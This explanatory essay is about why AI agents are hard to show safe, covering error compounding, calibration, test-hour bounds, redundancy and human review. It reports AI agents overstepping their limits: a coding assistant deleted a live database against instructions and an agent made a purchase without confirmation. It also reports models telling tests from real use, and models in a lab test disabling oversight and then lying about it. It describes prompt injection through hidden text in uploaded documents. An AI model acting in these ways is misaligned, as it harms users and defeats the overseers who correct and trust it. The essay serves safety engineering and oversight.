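AI agents can complete long tasks more often than their error rate per step suggests, because they can repair errors. If errors are independent and the agent or the software around it corrects nine in ten, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from about 37% to 90%. Errors may also cluster in a few tasks. If 1% of tasks go wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but 99% of tasks finish without an error.

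An AI agent's success rate per step may fall as a task goes on. In a 100-step task, if the rate drops from 99% to 98% after the fiftieth step, the chance of completing every step correctly is about 22%, compared with 37% if it stays at 99%. An early error can also spoil later steps that the agent carries out correctly. If a dispatch agent saves the wrong address, it can pick the right ambulance and the fastest route and still send the crew to the wrong house.

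Failure rates do rise with the length of the task, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report adds that when several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others. An early example of performance declining over time was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which invented facts and gave hostile replies in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long tasks as an open research question, so the 37% figure illustrates the problem and does not predict how any product will perform. To know that the problem was fixed, an operator would need a measured success rate on whole tasks of the length it plans to delegate.

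### Confidence that does not separate right answers from wrong ones

An operator can tolerate some errors if the system's stated confidence shows which cases to check. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two dispatch programs each get 900 of 1,000 calls right:

- Program A states 90% confidence on every call. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives dispatchers no help in finding the 100 errors. If they review 100 calls at random, they catch about 10.
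- Program B states 98% confidence on 900 calls and 18% on the other 100, and both figures turn out to be accurate. Dispatchers who review the 100 low-confidence calls catch 82 of the 100 errors.

Program B has what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. To measure it, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, program A scores 0.5 and program B about 0.9.

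Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but all the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks.

Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, has hardly improved on GAIA, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. It has generally improved on the airline tasks, but from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The calibration results alone make this problem look closer to being solved than it is.

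Agents can be overconfident partly because their stated confidence is just more text that the model generates. The Princeton team asked agents for their confidence after each task because users of commercial models mostly can't see the internal calculations that might give a better estimate. Bad test questions can also make an agent look overconfident, because a wrong answer key can cause its correct answers to be graded as mistakes. Calibration scores improved when the team dropped the faulty airline tasks.

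AI systems can give wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and he bought a full-fare ticket on that advice. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had been able to detect that its answer was unreliable, it could have referred him to the written policy or a member of staff.

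The National Academies' requirement for uncertainty quantification applies to individual inputs, so a system that is well calibrated only on average would not meet it. A service can check this on its own past cases. Most errors should fall among the low-confidence cases, and those cases should be few enough for staff to review.

### Errors that nobody can trace

An engineer can take apart a failed valve and find the worn seal, but a machine-learning program has no such part to find. Sifakis explains in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that such a program's behaviour comes from the interaction of millions of numerical settings rather than explicit rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, predict particular failures or show that they won't happen. The National Academies say that the size of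 foundation models and their training data has so far made it virtually impossible to trace failures to their causes.

When staff don't know why an AI system made a mistake, it is hard for them to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a benefit program wrongly refuses a woman with two part-time jobs. Staff can add her case to the training data, and the program may then approve her claim. But they don't know whether it refused her because of the two jobs, her irregular income or a misread payslip, so they can't tell who else it is refusing for the same reason. If she appeals, she also can't dispute the reason for the refusal, because nobody can tell her what it was.

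A correct answer can hide a flaw in how an AI system reached it. A dispatch program might prioritize calls from a certain care home because it has learned the home's phone number rather than because of what callers say. Its decisions would be right until the home changed its number. *Science of Safe AI* includes the view that a model that is right for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. The paper also notes that monitoring a system in use has limits, because the correct answer is often unknown at the time.

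The National Academies would consider an error traceable if engineers could link it to particular training data or to conditions outside the system's operating limits. A log of every action an agent took is easier to provide and can help investigators see where a task went wrong, but it doesn't record why the agent took those actions.

### Manipulation through inputs

People can also make a system fail on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or database, and an agent that processes the material follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. A claimant could, for example, upload a medical letter containing an instruction to approve the claim, written in white text on a white background. Bengio and colleagues consider these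 attacks particularly hard to prevent because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

The National Academies warn of sycophancy, in which a language model's answer shifts towards what the user seems to want. Users can cause this without meaning to. For example, if a frightened caller insists that his chest pain is only indigestion, the software might agree.

The Princeton results don't show how well agents resist deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues left out of their study. Their reworded instructions were harmless. They did test whether agents gave in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority, but the customers making them were simulated and were not skilled attackers. Research on image recognition has a similar gap. According to *Science of Safe AI*, it often covers only small mathematical changes to a picture, but real conditions include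 rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

The National Academies define robustness as accuracy under a known range of disturbances. That definition works for disturbances such as weather, but an attacker will look for one outside the range. Until models can resist such attacks, operators can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do. An agent that reads claimants' documents but cannot make payments might recommend paying a fraudulent claim, but someone else would still have to make the payment.

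### Acting beyond what was authorised

An AI agent can exceed its authority even without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues cite cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Instructions make a forbidden action less likely, but they don't block it the way withholding a password would. Some of the most capable models of 2026 still did not reliably stay within their authority in their developers' own tests.

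On the airline tasks, the judge model checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and exceptions the rules did not allow. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most capable model from each company did best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Most violations were low or moderate in severity.

This is progress, but the measurements are rough. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises reliability concerns. The scoring also understates some serious failures. The judge's instructions classify exposing personal data as "high" severity, but the formula treats scores in that range as medium and gives them half weight. Each model was run five times on 26 tasks, and those 130 runs are too few to show whether an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks.

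The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that makes a minor violation (weight 0.25) on one task in 25 therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that wipes a database (weight 1) on one task in 100. Because the score can't distinguish the two, operators should look at the worst failures separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, says agents commonly have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, because an agent can break a rule and still get a good result. For example, an airline agent might skip the identity check and still help the right customer.

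Tests may also fail to show how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. In one laboratory test, models that had been told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. An operator can block a particular action from outside the model, for example by giving the model an account that has no permission to delete records. This is harder when the model needs the permission for its normal work, as an airline's AI agent does to cancel flights.

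### The distance to safety targets

Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would solve the problem, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

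They also acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. The overall score is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so a high score on one can hide a low score on another. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency, Princeton gives it 0.95 for robustness and 0.79 overall. For a benefit office that cares most about equal treatment, the consistency score is more relevant than the overall score.

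Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems became generally more reliable after January 2025 and invented facts less often, but that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Not every such answer would injure a patient, because a doctor or patient might reject bad advice. A service that acted on the answers automatically would lack that protection.

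Sifakis calls a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour impossible to achieve with today's AI components. Image accuracy is a poorer guide to how far AI falls short. The National Academies compare an error rate of 10⁻⁹ with an accuracy of 97.0%, a figure from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le. That figure is a score per picture, not per hour, and a picture counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses.

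Comparing such a score with an hourly target requires knowing how often picture errors lead to accidents. Suppose a car's camera takes 10 pictures a second, the program misreads 3% of them, or about 1,080 an hour, and the car is in danger only if the program misreads nine in a row. If the errors were independent, this would happen about 0.03⁹ × 36,000 = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, so a program with 97% accuracy would meet the target of 10⁻⁹.

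But errors in consecutive pictures are correlated. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van looks much the same in nine consecutive pictures, so a program that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. If the car meets such a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, the dangerous failure rate is about 10⁻³ per hour, a million times the target, even if the program reads nearly all the other pictures correctly. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how far the car is from being safe. Engineers have to find out which errors persist from one picture to the next, and whether radar or another safeguard catches them.

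## How much evidence it takes to show that a system is safe

A day of testing can show that a system fails often, but showing that it almost never fails takes much longer, because engineers have to keep testing well past the point where a less safe system would probably have failed. For the strictest targets, the test would last longer than recorded history. Engineers can shorten it by using other evidence, or they can design the system so that they don't have to show that any single program is that reliable, but both approaches depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

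### The rule of three

A dispatch program that handles 1,000 emergency calls without a dangerous error may still have a failure rate well above zero. If each call independently has a chance *p* of a dangerous error, the chance of *n* calls in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that averages one dangerous error per 1,000 calls would therefore get through 1,000 calls without one about 37% of the time.

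Statisticians look for the failure probability *p* at which *n* trials in a row without a failure would have only a 5% chance of happening. They set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* failure-free trials, and the approximation is known as the rule of three. Any system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

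After 1,000 calls without an error, the bound is 3 in 1,000, so a desk that takes 1,000 calls a day can't yet rule out three dangerous errors a day. One dangerous error during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The rule also works for hours of operation. To show that it meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a system would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single unit. The table applies the same calculation to the upper limit of each safety integrity level (SIL).

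| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2: 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3: 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4: 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Aviation: 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

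Equipment that acts only on demand can be much easier to test. SIL 4 allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so the test needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If engineers can create a realistic demand every minute, the test takes about three weeks.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that no practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They add that such systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than 10 copies.

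Fixing a bug makes a program better but makes the next bug harder to find. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

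Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report diminishing returns from testing a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

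Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no earlier knowledge of it should expect an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours first.

Software can still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But operators learned how reliable the switches were by running many copies for years. Doing the same with a new safety-critical system would expose the public to the risk of failure before anyone knew how high it was.

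Regulators had found two ways around the problem by the early 1990s. Aviation authorities asked for good development practice instead of setting a numerical failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini considered this far short of proof. British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add other protection if a plant needed greater reliability. The nuclear approach is better suited to AI because it limits how much safety depends on a claim that nobody can test.

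Modest targets are easier to demonstrate. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) is the best-known application of this reasoning to AI. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this.

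This is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone during the test. If they do, or if their makers want to show that they are better than people, the distances grow. Kalra and Paddock calculated them for three kinds of harm, with the times for the same 100-car fleet:

| Kind of harm | To show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such harm occurs in the test | To measure the cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | To show a rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower |
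|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The distances in the last column give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. If the cars reduced deaths by only 5%, the test would need 215 billion miles. The same formula gives roughly 1 billion miles for cars that halved deaths.

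The 275 million figure also depends on the choice of benchmark. Kalra and Paddock use the death rate for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times higher. Without motorcycles, the human rate would be lower and it would take more miles to show that the cars match it. The calculation also treats the human rate as exact and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At a confidence level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

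*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), quotes a message in which Strigini defended the argument. He agreed with its conclusion but pointed out that it assumes that accident-free driving is the only evidence and that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Developers try to get around the first condition by using other evidence, but the second makes their task harder.

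### Evidence that shortens the test

In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, relevant experience with earlier systems counts as extra failure-free hours. If a supplier's earlier program ran for 900,000 hours without a failure and the new one has run for 100,000, the supplier might claim a million hours. That assumes the programs are alike in every way that affects safety, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. The supplier also has to justify the claim with real experience. If engineers want a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but test for only 1,000, the other 999,000 have to come from what they believed before the test.

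A development method's good track record is weaker evidence of safety than one might hope. If a method has produced a safe system ten times out of ten, and the developer knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11-in-12 chance that the next system will be safe, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be.

A fleet of a thousand cars collects driving hours a thousand times as fast as one car. Adding those hours together assumes that the fleet meets the same variety of conditions as one car would over a much longer time. But if all the cars drive in one city for one year, they cover only one winter, and a fault that appears only in an unusual ice storm may go undetected in the whole fleet. Before release, a dispatch service can safely collect cases in shadow mode, as long as it can find out afterwards what the right decision would have been.

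**Simulation.** A simulator can produce rare situations on demand. In the earlier example, a car met a half-hidden pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. If the software passes 10,000 such encounters in simulation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 encounters, or 3 in 10 million hours of driving. A few days of computing could replace 10 million hours on the road for this one danger. The result assumes that the simulated pedestrians are as hard to see as real ones and that the estimate of one encounter in 1,000 hours is right. It also covers only the danger that engineers thought to simulate.

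Systems that make decisions less often are easier to test in this way. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the flight target, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. A program that decides benefit claims seems well suited to such tests. However, testers also have to know the right answer, as Butler and Finelli point out, and a caseworker may need an hour to check a disputed claim.

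Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so analysts can compare driverless cars with human drivers on injuries much sooner than on deaths. Analysts who use injuries as a proxy for deaths have to assume that driverless cars have about as many injuries per death as human drivers do. That assumption could fail if the cars avoid most low-speed collisions but sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed. They might cause half as many injuries per mile, but if each injury were three times as likely to be fatal, deaths per mile would rise by 50%.

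Differences in reporting can also distort the comparison. Kalra and Paddock put reported crashes at 190 per 100 million miles but estimate the true total at 382. A company that records every bump would look worse than human drivers if analysts compared its full log with police reports.

Evidence from several of these methods is stronger than evidence from one. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a good development record followed by a long test without failures brings no dramatic improvement. Combining methods may be enough for less demanding targets, such as a rate of injury crashes.

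### When old evidence stops counting

A test shows how safe one version of a system is in one setting. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that a bad repair can make the program worse without limit. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. In some large, old systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

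Machine learning makes the problem worse because retraining can change a program's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. If a supplier updates the dispatch program every 30 days, each version handles about 30,000 calls. Even if a version never makes a dangerous error, its record alone can't show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 calls. To claim a lower rate, the desk has to argue that results from earlier versions still apply to the new one. Testing the new version on past calls helps, but the supplier may have trained it on those same calls.

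A change of setting can have the same effect even if the software is unchanged. Suppose the program mishandles one in ten calls over very poor phone lines and makes no other errors. If 1 call in 1,000 comes over such a line, the program fails once in 10,000 calls. If a new phone network raises the share of poor lines to 5%, it fails once in 200 calls, 50 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. We can do so for the dispatch desk only because the example assumes that poor lines are the sole cause of failure and that their share is known.

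### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Engineers can look for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to check known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. A related specification, PAS 8800, requires artificial edge cases (rare situations at the limits of what a system is built for) but does not prescribe how to create them.

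*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models for this search. One model writes scenarios from a description of the autonomous system, its safety requirements and its surroundings. A second model criticises the scenarios, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs the revised scenarios, and the software either varies the ones that caused problems or tries new ones. The process runs on a laptop. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the methods they compared it with.

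Such a search can find faults that engineers would have missed. But the language model chooses scenarios because they are difficult, so the share that end in failure doesn't directly measure how often the system will fail on the road. The two models may also miss the same situations, so dangers may remain even if the search finds nothing.

Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a program will behave correctly for every input in a defined range. For example, a proof might show that no small change in the brightness of a picture can make the program miss a stop sign. According to a National Academies review of work up to the end of 2024, researchers were testing these methods mainly on small sets of images, and the methods were orders of magnitude short of handling the vision programs used in cars. The computation required can grow exponentially as the analysis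 becomes more detailed. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods up to foundation models and still get meaningful safety guarantees.

By 2026 there was little sign of a breakthrough in proving AI systems safe. Sifakis still describes them as opaque and unpredictable, unlike traditional systems, which engineers can trust because they can prove things about them. Even a complete proof would cover only a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Rain and fog are hard to describe as simple changes to an image, so a program might have such a proof and still fail in bad weather.

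### Building a safer whole from weaker parts

Since engineers can't prove that an AI program is safe enough by itself, they can add simpler equipment, such as a monitor, a separate program that checks each output against fixed rules before it takes effect. At the dispatch desk, a monitor might block any order that sends an ambulance already on another job, or one much farther from the caller than another free ambulance. If the dispatch program makes a dangerous error in 1 order in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors, a dangerous error gets through in 1 order in 100,000. The monitor can't catch an error that its rules don't cover, such as a plausible but wrong address.

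Blocking an order also leaves a patient without an ambulance, so a backup has to send one. A simple backup controller could treat every call as urgent and send the nearest free vehicle. It would waste many trips, but its program could be short enough for engineers to check completely. Suppose the AI program fails on 1 call in 1,000, and the engineers are 99% sure that the backup contains no dangerous fault. The chance that both fail on a given call is then at most 1 in 100,000, even if a faulty backup would fail on every call that the AI program gets wrong.

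This calculation depends on having good grounds for the 99% figure and a reliable way to detect failures and switch to the backup in time. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple parts, partly because engineers can then concentrate on dangerous failures rather than every possible mistake. They also noticed a trend toward combining functions, with plans to run all of an aircraft's software on a few large computers. An AI agent that takes over several jobs at a dispatch desk could weaken this separation in the same way.

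Engineers can also install two channels, which are complete systems that do the same job in different ways, so that one can succeed when the other fails. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). But if a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, these common-cause failures alone occur once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001), so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. A third channel exposed to the same cause would hardly help. Reducing the common-cause failures from a tenth of each channel's failures to a hundredth would make the pair fail about one-ninth as often.

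### Programs that fail together

Channels can fail together even if they share no faulty part. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of calls are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard calls and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 calls overall. If their failures on hard calls are independent, both fail on the same call once in 10,000 calls (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), the same rate as if a tenth of failures shared a cause.

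In *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed at an average rate of 0.0007 per input over a million inputs. If failures were independent, two versions with that rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. The versions actually failed together much more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Later experiments confirmed the result. Combining different versions still made the system more reliable than a single program, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

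Butler and Finelli add that testing can reveal dependence between programs but can't establish independence at the strictest reliability levels. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate that a three-version system fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

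AI models show a similar problem. In the exam-question tests by Kim and colleagues, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A system that stops whenever two models disagree would therefore have caught only about 40% of their joint errors. A safety engineer also needs to know how often both models are wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't show. Until someone measures that rate on real emergency calls, a dispatch desk shouldn't estimate it by multiplying the two models' failure rates. A fixed-rule monitor is probably a better second channel than another language model, because it works differently and engineers can inspect its rules.

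### What a higher success rate costs

Most AI tests measure much lower success rates than safety targets require. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to a chosen level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, in which a task's length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

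On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the tasks it could handle by a factor of almost 11. According to the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace, it would take about two years to reach 4 hours 49 minutes.

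METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A rough estimate is still possible from the two published figures, because METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results on a logarithmic scale of task length. If that curve still applied at 99%, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach that success rate only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This extrapolation is too uncertain to use as a measurement, but it shows how quickly the length of tasks a model can handle could shrink as the required success rate rises.

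Newer models are too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its estimates for individual models changed somewhat. In May 2026, it made the latest addition to its log, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, so the lengths measured for Claude Opus 4.5 will soon be out of date, if they aren't already.

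The success rates remain far from a safety target. An 80% success rate means one failure in five attempts, while even SIL 1 allows no more than one failure in ten demands. The comparison is loose because METR mostly uses software tasks, where many failures would hurt nobody. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. An operator who could tell these tasks apart in advance could give the model only the ones it always completes. But a full METR evaluation has only about 1,000 runs, six on each task. Even if a model passed every run and the runs were independent, the rule of three would show only that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000.

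## When human review catches errors and when it does not

Because testing can't show that an AI program is safe enough to act alone, operators often have a person approve its decisions. The added safety depends on the share of its errors the person catches, which varies greatly with how the operator sets up the review.

### From the machine's output to the sign-off

Suppose a woman calls the dispatch desk about nausea and an aching jaw, and she may be having a heart attack. The software labels the call "stomach upset, not urgent" and recommends putting it at the back of the queue. The dispatcher has to press a key to approve the recommendation.

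To catch the mistake, the dispatcher needs time to check the label and information that doesn't come from the software. If her screen shows only the software's summary, and the summary leaves out the jaw pain, the label will look right, so she has to hear the recording or speak to the caller. She also needs the skill to know that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack, and the authority to move the call up the queue without asking a supervisor. Managers must also not penalise her for overrides or slow handling, or she will learn to approve doubtful cases.

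The error can get through if any of these five conditions fails. If each held on 90% of calls, independently of the others, all five would hold on about 59% (0.9⁵).

### What a reviewer's catch rate is worth

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error on 1 call in 100. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors reduces the rate to 1 in 1,000, which is the tenfold reduction in risk that HSE allows for an ordinary human response to an alarm. A reviewer who catches 30% reduces it only to 7 in 1,000, so the service pays for the review but most of the risk remains.

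The desk takes 1,000 calls a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take one person 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than a working day even without breaks. Thirty seconds is also too short to listen to most emergency calls.

Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. Suppose software handles 1,000 emergency calls and gets 990 right. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of those 990 decisions, she adds about 10 errors. Even if she catches nine of the software's ten errors, about 11 decisions will be wrong instead of 10. Review may still be an improvement if her errors mostly send ambulances to people who don't need them, but managers can't tell if they count only the errors she caught.

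Better software can make review less effective, because the reviewer sees errors less often and comes to expect them less. Suppose the supplier reduces dangerous errors from 1 in 100 calls to 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 90% to 30%. The number of dangerous errors that get through then falls only from 10 to 7 per 10,000 calls.

### Why watching is harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers who think the operator is unreliable try to automate her job, but leave her the tasks they can't work out how to automate. She then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The paper discusses chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft.

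Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

Taking over from an automated system is harder for someone who has only been watching it. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator steps in, so she needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills operators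 had gained from manual work, which later generations would not have.

If a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for a task, its staff have no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called checking such decisions an impossible task. Her argument is weaker for the dispatch desk, where the dispatcher can ask the caller for information the software didn't have, than for a program that forecasts demand on a power grid from thousands of measurements.

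She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. But language models often give wrong answers that look right.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and attributed both to how people divide their attention. Complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Automation bias can make people miss a problem that a decision aid hasn't flagged, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. An employer can therefore make even a conscientious operator more complacent by giving her more tasks.

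### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

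The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if a crash had become unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Avoiding the crash was therefore up to the operator.

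The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the 19-minute trip looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds after the software first detected the pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so she could reasonably expect another uneventful trip. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash. That driver had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot ready over the controls, and record unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB also blamed Uber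 for failing to supervise its operators adequately, though it had the tools to do so.

The operator was streaming a video instead of trying to keep watch, so the crash isn't a test of Bainbridge's half-hour limit. But a company that employs many people to watch uneventful trips should expect some of them to stop watching, and Uber had removed equipment that might have compensated for their inattention. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

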